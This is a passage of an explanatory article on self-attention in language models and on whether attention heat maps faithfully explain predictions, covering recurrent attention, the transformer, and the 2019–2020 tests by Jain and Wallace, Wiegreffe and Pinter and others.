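# Self-attention models in language processing and the use of attention maps to explain them

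## What is self-attention, and what would make an attention map an explanation?

Self-attention is an operation in neural networks that process text. At each position in the text, the network computes a new vector as a weighted sum of vectors from positions in the same text, and the words determine the weights. A transformer is a network that stacks many self-attention layers, with simpler layers in between. Almost all large language models are transformers or close relatives.

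The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for any one position, so they can be treated as shares. A table of these shares for one text is an attention map. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map, with a stronger colour for a larger weight, and for about a decade many have read these maps as explanations of which words led the model to its output. This practice began with an older kind of network that had a single layer of attention. Whether it is also justified for transformers depends on how the two kinds of network work and on what one means by an explanation, which is not obvious.

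### One vector for a whole sentence

The first neural translation systems consisted of two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it recomputes at every step from the new word and the previous state. One network, the encoder, read the source sentence and condensed it into a single vector, which was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty. The other, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector.

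Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. Their remedy was to keep the encoder's hidden states for all source positions, h₁, h₂ and so on, and to let the decoder draw on them afresh for every word it wrote. Before producing output word i, the decoder has a state sᵢ₋₁. The network then computes three things in turn:

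eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The first line scores how well source position j fits the next word. Two learned matrices, W and U, transform the decoder's state and the encoder's hidden state. The network adds the results, applies the tanh function to the sum, and multiplies by a learned vector v to get one number. Researchers call this additive attention because of the addition. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, called the attention weights. The third line is the weighted sum, which produces the context vector cᵢ that the decoder uses to choose the next word. The network learns the scoring along with everything else from pairs of translated sentences, without labels showing which French word matches which English one.

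Bahdanau and colleagues compared the two designs on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain design scored 17.8 and the design with attention scored 26.8. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, a network with attention scored 21.5, higher than the plain network trained on longer sentences. The plain design's errors look like failures of memory. One long test sentence about doctors' admitting privileges ends "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The plain network started well but ended with the French for "based on his state of health", while the network with attention preserved the meaning to the end.

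The same paper printed the weights as grey-scale grids, with English words along one side and French along the other. Later attention maps descend from these grids. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal, but they ran backwards for "European Economic Area" because French reverses the order of those words. The encoder consisted of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, so each hidden state hⱼ held information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position j. Strictly speaking, each column of the grid therefore shows the weights αᵢⱼ on a hidden state rather than on a word.

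### Attention within a single text

Bahdanau's attention connects two texts. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate over attention as explanation, calls this cross-attention and contrasts it with self-attention, which connects parts of the same text. Researchers moved from cross-attention to self-attention in steps, and the early papers do not all use the word "self-attention" in the same sense.

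Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, put attention inside an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and erases. In an ordinary LSTM, everything the network retains of earlier words has to pass through the current state. Their version kept a separate memory slot for every earlier word, computed weights over those slots at each new word, and used the weighted summary in place of the previous state. On newspaper text, it reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 108, against 115 for a plain LSTM of the same size. The model still had to read from left to right, one word at a time.

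*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a model without recurrence that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The model softly aligned each word of one sentence with words of the other, scoring pairs by a dot product, then compared the aligned pairs and added up the results. The basic version got 86.3 per cent of test pairs right with 382,000 parameters, the same accuracy as the attention LSTM of Cheng and colleagues, which had 3.4 million. Applying attention within each sentence first, an optional step, raised the figure to 86.8. Without recurrence, the model could process all positions at once, but it handled word order poorly. Given a sentence saying that horses pull a carriage holding people and a dog, both versions wrongly concluded that horses ride in a carriage pulled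 by a dog.

A third usage of the term "self-attention" causes some confusion. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a single pooling step on top of a bidirectional LSTM. This step scores each word from its own hidden state and learned parameters, without comparing it to another word, and outputs a handful of weighted summaries of the whole sentence. The transformer's self-attention produces a new vector for every position, with weights that depend on pairs of positions. Lin and colleagues printed heat maps of restaurant reviews and presented ease of interpretation as a side benefit. Despite the paper's title, those maps belong with the recurrent models.

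### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author of the 2016 inference paper, had proposed replacing recurrence with attention. In a transformer, each token (a word or a piece of one) starts as a learned vector. The network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because a weighted sum alone does not depend on word order. The resulting vectors then pass through the layers.

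In a layer, the network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and obtains three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. The query of one position and the key of another together set the attention weight between them. The value is what gets passed on. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

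Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and the softmax works along each row. Compared with the additive score, the small network inside the scoring has gone, and plain matrix multiplication, which modern chips do very fast, has taken its place. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores in range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so long vectors give large scores, and large scores push the softmax to extremes where learning stalls.

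For example, an attention head could process the sentence "dogs chase cats" using queries, keys and values with two entries each. The numbers used here are invented, but in a real model they would result from training.

| Word | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| chase | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| cats | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

To update "chase", the head takes the dot product of its query (1, 0) with the three keys, which gives 2 for "dogs", 0 for "chase" itself and 1 for "cats". Dividing by √2 gives 1.41, 0 and 0.71. The exponentials of these are 4.11, 1 and 2.03, with a sum of 7.14, and dividing by that sum gives the weights 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28. The new vector for "chase" is therefore 0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1), or (0.86, 0.42). The same arithmetic for the other two words completes the attention map:

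| Position being updated | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| chase | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| cats | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Each row sums to 1, but the column totals vary. "Chase" receives 1.22 in total and "cats" only 0.67, which is why people are tempted to rank words by the attention they receive. The map does not depend on the value vectors, so replacing all three would change everything the head passes on but leave every cell the same.

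A transformer layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own map. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64. It joined their outputs and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. A single head has to combine all the relevant context for a position in one average. In their tests, one full-width head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 narrow heads also scored somewhat lower than eight.

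A residual connection adds the input of the attention step to its output. The vector at each position is therefore its previous value plus what the heads add, and information can pass up through the stack without going through any attention weight. The feed-forward layer that follows consists of two matrix multiplications with a cut-off at zero between them, and it has its own residual connection. The transformer applies this layer to each position separately, so it moves nothing between positions. But it can substantially change what a position holds, and the attention map does not record that change.

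### Why it displaced recurrence

Self-attention's most obvious advantage was speed. A recurrent network needs n sequential steps to process n words, because each state depends on the one before. A self-attention layer processes all positions at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in twelve hours on eight graphics processors. Their larger model, trained for three and a half days, scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems. They mentioned in passing that attention maps might also make models easier to interpret.

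Their other argument concerned distance. In a recurrent network, information from a word twenty places back has to survive twenty updates, whereas in a self-attention layer any two words are one step apart. They argued that shorter paths make relations between distant words easier to learn. Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Why Self-Attention?*. They gave translation models pairs of German sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject, and counted how often a model assigned the higher probability to the correct one. With more than ten words between subject and verb, the transformer was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the best recurrent network 96.3, and from a distance of thirteen words the recurrent network did as well or better. Convolutional networks, which also have shorter paths than recurrent ones, were right only 84.9 per cent of the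 time. The transformer's clear advantage was in choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word. So, at least for translation models of that size, path length is a much weaker argument for self-attention than parallel training. The architecture directly links any two distant words, but that does not establish that a model relies on the link in a given sentence.

### Encoders, decoders and the number of maps

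The 2017 transformer had an encoder for the source text and a decoder for the translation. Later models mostly kept one half. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained an encoder, in which every position attends to the whole text. Some of the tokens were hidden, and the model learned to predict them from the text on both sides. GPT, OpenAI's 2018 model, was a decoder, in which a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, because the model learns to predict the next token and must not have access to it. Decoders enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. In the example above, the mask would give "dogs" a weight of 1.00 on itself, change the row for "chase" to 0.80, 0.20 and 0, and leave the row for "cats" as it is. Early words in a decoder therefore receive attention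 from more positions than late words, regardless of their meaning.

BERT also adds tokens that are not words, one at the start of every input and a separator after each sentence. To classify a text, it feeds the final hidden state of the start token to an output layer. Each of these added tokens has its own row and column in every attention map.

For someone who wants to read the weights, the two designs compare as follows.

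| | Recurrent network with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Maps for one text | One | Layers × heads (144 in BERT-base) |
| Attention steps before the output | One | One per layer (12 in BERT-base) |
| What the weights combine | Hidden states of the recurrent encoder | Values computed from the layer below |
| What else mixes the words | The recurrence, before attention | The attention of all earlier layers |

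BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head produces its own attention map. For a 20-token sentence, these 144 maps contain 57,600 weights, whereas a recurrent classifier with attention would have 20. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 64 heads for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which gives 5,120 maps. Anyone who shows a single picture of attention in such a model has either chosen one head or averaged over many, and that choice is part of the explanation.

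Recent models complicate the count by using fewer full-attention layers. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, so many developers have replaced most of these layers with ones that need less. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as having three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which gives its largest version 15 full-attention layers out of 60. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 24 out of 93 and estimates, using some assumed dimensions, that this cuts the memory for stored context at a million tokens from about 2.5 tebibytes to 24 gibibytes. Other designs restrict most layers to a window of recent tokens. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*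 (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as models that keep full attention in only a minority of layers.

A windowed layer still has an attention map, with zeros everywhere outside the window. The linear layers of Qwen3.5 have no map in the usual sense. Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that such a layer skips the token-to-token table and writes to a small memory that holds a compressed running summary of the past. This memory is an improved version of the fixed-size vector of 2014. The developers keep some full attention for much the same reason that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention: exact details of a long text are hard to fit into a state of fixed size, as *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes. The layers without maps also matter. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested models on looking up entries in a dictionary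 given in the text. Removing the earliest linear layer reduced accuracy to 0.05 or less in every model studied, although all the full-attention layers were still in place. A complete set of attention maps for one of these models would therefore omit a layer that the model needs for this task.

### What an explanation has to do

People usually look at an attention map for a local explanation, which is an account of why the model gave this output for this text. Bibal and colleagues distinguish this from global explanation, which concerns how a model behaves in general. A head that regularly links verbs to their objects may help explain the model globally without explaining any single output. A common form of local explanation is an attribution, which scores each input word by how much it influenced the output. In a recurrent classifier, the attention weights already have this form, with one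 number per word, but in a transformer someone has to construct an attribution from the maps.

It is easy to produce a score for each word, but harder to say when those scores are a good explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the model's reasons.

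Asking people whether a heat map looks right therefore cannot show that it is faithful, and neither can showing that people work better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps showed what the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that models supposed to be interpretable by design deserve no special status, and they use attention as their example. Attention weights are part of the model's computation, which is a reason to hope that they are faithful, but their faithfulness still has to be checked.

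A heat map implies that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and this can be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The third, on which heat maps depend most, is that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse this third assumption, and it is false of much ordinary language. In "not good", the contribution of "good" depends entirely on "not", and a map with one number per word cannot show that dependence.

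Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against requiring an explanation to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find inputs where the two diverge. If one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would fail. They therefore want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, established for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. This seems right, and it means that neither a single striking failure nor a single striking picture shows whether attention maps are faithful.

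### Measuring importance without attention

Testing an attribution requires another way to measure what the model depends on. Gradient importance does this by taking the derivative of the output probability with respect to each input word's vector. A large derivative means that a slight change to that vector would shift the output considerably. The measure has a clear but narrow meaning, because it covers only slight changes. If a review contains so much praise that the model gives it a probability of being positive close to 1, slightly changing any word's vector barely changes the probability, so every gradient is close to zero.

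Ablation is a cruder method. It removes or blanks part of the input, or part of the model such as a head, then runs the model again and records how the output changes. Doing this for one word at a time gives the leave-one-out score. Ablation tests whether the output actually depends on the removed part, which is what an explanation ought to capture, but the results can mislead. When a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either one may change nothing, and it would be wrong to infer that neither counted. A text with missing words may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change comes from the unusual input rather than from losing those particular words. Much of the evidence on attention comes from comparing attention weights with these two measures. Disagreement is evidence against the weights as an explanation, but it isn't conclusive because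 neither measure is fully reliable.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer, turned ablation into two scores that many later studies use. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

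comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its prediction when the top-ranked words are deleted. A high value is good because it suggests the model relied on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. Despite the name, a low value is good because it suggests the words were enough for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues illustrate both measures with a multiple-choice question whose answer is "Forest". Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.35 without the highlighted words and to 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10, which are both good scores.

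These measurements require choosing how many words count as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number that human annotators mark in the dataset, or repeat the measurement with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. They also score random rankings as a baseline, without which the figures are hard to interpret. On film reviews, deleting words in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, because a model loses confidence as text is removed. The scores also depend on the model, so two explanation methods can be compared fairly only if they explain the same model.

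One of their results shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A recurrent network with one attention layer read reports of clinical trials and decided whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed some outcome. Ranking the words by attention weight agreed well with the passages that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.506 where a random ranking scored 0.014. Yet deleting the words with the highest weights affected the prediction no more than deleting words at random (comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for the random ranking). Ranking by gradients gave almost no agreement with the annotators (0.016) but a higher comprehensiveness of 0.046. The model was weak, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues caution that poor models tend to give poor rankings by any method. But a reader who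 had only the heat maps would have seen attention on the right sentences and had no reason to suspect that the prediction did not depend on them.

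## Why were attention weights read as explanations in recurrent models, and what did tests find?

Trust in such heat maps began with translation, where anyone who knows both languages can check the weights against the meaning of the words. Bahdanau and colleagues offered their grids as a way to inspect how the network aligns two sentences, and one of their examples shows why it can make sense to spread the weight over several words. The French for "the" may be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun that follows. When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", it attended to both English words to produce "l'". *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed its maps next to reference alignments, which they matched imperfectly. Such a match makes a map plausible, but does not establish that the map is faithful to how the network produced its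 output.

The practice of reading attention weights as explanations spread to text classification, even though that task has no reference alignment to check the weights against. Lin and colleagues, for example, coloured restaurant reviews by attention weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) list several papers that present attention as a source of insight into a model, and admit that one of them had made the claim himself.

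Medicine was a more serious use. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the visits in a patient's health record, using data on about 264,000 patients. They already saw a difficulty that others would rediscover: if a recurrent network produces the states that attention weighs, the recurrence makes the weights hard to interpret. So they turned the usual design round. Two recurrent networks read the visits from the latest to the earliest, but they produce only weights. The things weighed are plain sums of learned vectors, one for each diagnosis, drug or procedure code in a visit. The contribution of code k in visit j to the predicted score is then

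ω = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ wₖ) xⱼₖ

Here αⱼ is the weight of the visit, βⱼ is a vector that rescales each entry of the code's learned vector wₖ, and W is the output layer. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code occurs in the visit and 0 if not. Choi and colleagues point out that a doctor can learn from α alone which visit mattered, but not why. Their formula holds the weights fixed, although the weights depend on the codes. It still gives a much more careful interpretation than a heat map of α, but most recurrent models with attention could not be interpreted this way.

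### The case for reading the weights

In an ordinary recurrent classifier, the attention layer sits just before the output. If hₜ is the hidden state at word t, αₜ its attention weight and θ the vector of the output layer, the score for a class (leaving out a constant) is

θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ = Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

The weights multiply the states directly, and only a linear layer follows. A state with weight 0 adds nothing to the score, and doubling a weight doubles what its state adds. Few other numbers in a neural network affect the output this directly, so it was reasonable to look at the weights.

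But the heat map omits θ · hₜ, the score that a state would produce if it had all the attention. The state's contribution to the right-hand side is its weight times this score. The map also labels hₜ with word t alone, although the state can carry information from other words. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) had already examined how strongly the decisions of inference models respond to the attention, in addition to the raw weights. Systematic tests followed in 2019.

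### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They trained models on seven two-class problems, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and inference between sentences. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM. For contrast, they trained a simple encoder that transforms each word separately.

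They used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out score. τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average τ over the test texts, with a range where the classes differ.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
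| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

For the LSTM, the agreement is weak everywhere and almost absent in the newsgroup task. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's τ counts the order of every pair of words, so hundreds of irrelevant words with tiny weights can outweigh agreement about the few that matter. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) instead used the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the large values. For an ordinary LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB, but only 0.19 on detecting paraphrased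 questions and 0.16 on one of the question-answering tasks. The low τ on film reviews therefore exaggerates the disagreement, at least about the most heavily weighted words. But noise cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the encoder without mixing had a far higher τ, and gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other better than either did with the LSTM's attention.

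### Other weights, same prediction

For their other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network's hidden states and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put a heavy weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights among the words changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged. For this review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argued that if a heat map highlighting "waste" explains the prediction, it is hard to see why one highlighting "was" would not.

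They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. In the classification tasks, they allowed the output probabilities to change by at most 0.01. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69. The clearest exception was discharge summaries that the model labelled as diabetic, probably because a handful of words indicate the diagnosis. Moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

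Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the states by their importance to the classifier above, which is an easier test than whether they identify important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. The texts were reviews and questions with five or ten possible labels. Some of the models attended to words and then to sentences, and others only to words.

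Removing the state with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights do carry information. But in the models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84 to 90 per cent of texts. Serrano and Smith therefore removed states from the highest weight down until the label changed. In recurrent models that attend to hundreds of words, they often had to remove a large fraction of the words, including many with tiny weights.

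Needing to remove many states before the label flips is only weak evidence against attention, since a review may express the same opinion in ten places. Stronger evidence is that removing states in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often flipped the label after fewer removals than removing them in order of the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient order flipped the label sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In those texts, a smaller set of states was enough to change the decision, but they were not the states with the highest attention weights.

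### The reply, and four further tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from replaced weights. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so no trained model produced the weights that an outside search inserts afterwards. The search also has much freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the weights on all of them feed into a single number, so many combinations would be expected to give the same result, especially when the search starts afresh for each text. They also argued that an attention map offers an explanation, which need not be the only one. They proposed four tests that avoid these problems.

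The simplest test was to train the same network with equal weights on all words. This lowered F1 (on a scale of 100) by less than one point on the two news datasets, 0.9 on SST, 2.3 on IMDB, 3.9 on anaemia and 6.9 on diabetes. If a model does just as well without learned attention, its robustness to shuffled weights is no evidence about attention in general, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets. That seems right, but the same result also counts against the heat maps people had drawn for such tasks.

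They then trained eight copies of each model from different random starting values to see how much attention varies without interference. On SST, the copies produced similar weights. For texts about patients without diabetes, the weights already differed widely between copies, so the extreme adversarial weights for those texts are less impressive.

In their third test, they froze the attention weights from the trained LSTM and gave them to a simple network that processes each word without its context. Arbitrary weights should not help this network. The table below shows the F1 scores, with the last row using weights from the adversarial models of the fourth test.

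| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than those the simple network learned itself, so they mark words that are useful for the task. But this does not show whether the LSTM relied on those words, because its state at a word it attends to could also carry information from the rest of the sentence.

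For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to match the original's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's. This addressed their own objection to searching for new weights text by text, because the weights now came from a working attention layer that had to work for every text. On IMDB, one such model reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, a comparable divergence lowered F1 by more than eight points. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the text-by-text search had exaggerated how freely attention can change, but conceded that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat a heat map as the one faithful account.

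They also pointed out that adversarial weights mostly fail as guides for the simple network, as the last row of the table shows. (Anaemia is an exception, which they attributed to a skewed dataset and to adversarial weights that had stayed closer to the originals.) This makes the adversarial maps worse descriptions of the task, but not necessarily of the adversarial models. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the adversarial training and raised a different concern. A model trained to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, is likely to pick up the same patterns, which limits how different its attention can become. And without knowing which explanations are plausible for a text, we cannot tell whether weights far from the originals are misleading or another good explanation.

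### Attention as a gate

The dispute had established that many models hardly notice their attention weights, but not why. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suggested that the answer depends on the task. When a classifier has only one text, the additive score of a state becomes

eᵢ = c · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

Because the learned vector c is the same for every text, the score of a state depends on that state alone. Other positions affect its weight only through the softmax, which rescales the scores. The mechanism is therefore nearly a gate, a component that multiplies a signal by a number computed from the same signal. In translation, the score also depends on what the decoder is about to produce, and in natural language inference it also depends on the other sentence.

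Their measurements fit the distinction. Using equal weights during both training and use lowered the accuracy of single-text models by about half a point on average. Imposing equal weights only after training lowered it by about 3.9 points, because the rest of the network had adapted to the learned weights. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent even when the model was trained with equal weights, and on a small translation dataset the BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

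Vashishth and colleagues' description of attention as a "gate" is weaker evidence against reading the weights as explanations than they suggest, since a gate that lets one word through and blocks another would be a good explanation. The small loss from equal weights is stronger evidence. The collapse on SNLI occurred because the classifier in their model receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's states, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the weights. With equal weights the model never uses the second sentence, and its score of 33.9 per cent is about what guessing among three answers would give. Such a model needs its attention weights, but a particular heat map may still highlight the wrong words. Jain and Wallace found some of their weakest correlations in question answering, where attention is just as necessary.

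Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, they mostly were. After shuffling, the highlighted words rarely made sense, yet the model still classified 84 per cent of the sampled reviews correctly. In a question-answering task, only 24 per cent of the answers survived the same treatment. (The gate argument does not extend to self-attention, where they found that shuffling weights did harm performance on single texts.)

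### States that contain their neighbours

The other diagnosis is that each weight belongs to a state that holds information from the rest of the text as well as from one word, as in the translation grids of 2014. The encoder comparisons support this. Serrano and Smith found that labels flipped much sooner when the encoder combined each word with only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better.

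Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the states are using conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of the states in the text. It approaches 1 when the vectors point the same way. LSTM states scored between 0.43 and 0.77, while random vectors of the same size scored between 0.02 and 0.30. When states are similar, changing the attention weights has little effect on their weighted average. The similarity may also explain some odd heat maps. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention, perhaps because the state at a full stop summarises the sentence before it.

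Tutek and Šnajder examined the factor that heat maps omit, θ · hₜ. They fed each hidden state to the output layer by itself, as if it had all the attention, and recorded the predicted probability. In an ordinary model for news topics, the average over all words was 0.887, so even neutral words produced nearly the full prediction. If θ · hₜ has about the same value at every position, the sum Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ) also has about that value, because the weights sum to 1. Shuffling the weights or moving the attention from "waste" to "was" then barely changes the sum.

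This diagnosis suggests training the states to stay closer to their words. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty on the squared distance between each state and the vector of its input word. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary model's F1 by 13.4 points and the modified model's by 43.3, while the penalty reduced F1 without shuffling only from 88.3 to 87.1. Training the network to predict masked words as a side task usually had a similar effect. Mohankumar and colleagues tried two other changes. One removes from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states, and the other adds a conicity penalty to the training objective. With the conicity penalty, the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell to 3.1 per cent, the correlation with gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and human judges preferred the new heat maps in 72.3 per cent of cases. Accuracy hardly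 fell on Yelp, but it dropped from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent on the CNN questions, and agreement with gradients got slightly worse on SNLI.

Bibal and colleagues describe a related method by Chrysostomou and Aletras, which multiplies each attention weight by a learned score for the word itself. They also report on a simpler change, forcing most weights to zero. This makes a heat map tidier, but Meister and colleagues found that it generally reduced agreement with other explanation methods. The successful changes make attention more faithful in models trained that way, but they do not improve the heat map of an existing model. Tutek and Šnajder also warn that their method is not foolproof.

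### What remained in dispute

By 2020 both sides of the debate accepted that attention in LSTM classifiers correlates poorly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights can accompany nearly the same predictions. They disagreed about what follows. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for an output, and for that purpose a second, incompatible heat map is a serious problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that someone who wants only a plausible rationale can accept several. The correlation test was later questioned as well. Bibal and colleagues cite work by Neely and colleagues, who found only slight agreement among established explanation methods. The evidence is mostly against the stronger claim that a heat map identifies the words an ordinary LSTM classifier relied on.

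Almost all of this evidence comes from models with one attention layer, or from the last attention layer in models with two. Tutek and Šnajder tested deeper recurrent encoders under a single attention layer. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary model's score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They call these results preliminary, but in all four datasets they tried, the weights mattered less when more layers had mixed the words before attention was applied.

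## How was the practice carried over to self-attention models, and what did the maps show?

Vaswani and colleagues closed their 2017 paper with an appendix of attention maps, all from the fifth of the encoder's six layers. One map shows only the row for the word "making", with a different colour for each head. Many of the heads attend to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Another shows two heads that seem to work out what "its" refers to, with very sharp attention from that word. In the body of the paper, they wrote that the heads clearly learn different tasks, and that many seem to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

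The encoder produces 48 maps for each sentence, eight in each of six layers, and the appendix shows only a few. These are enough to show that some heads form patterns a linguist would recognise, but not how common such heads are or whether the translations depend on them.

### A tool for looking at every head

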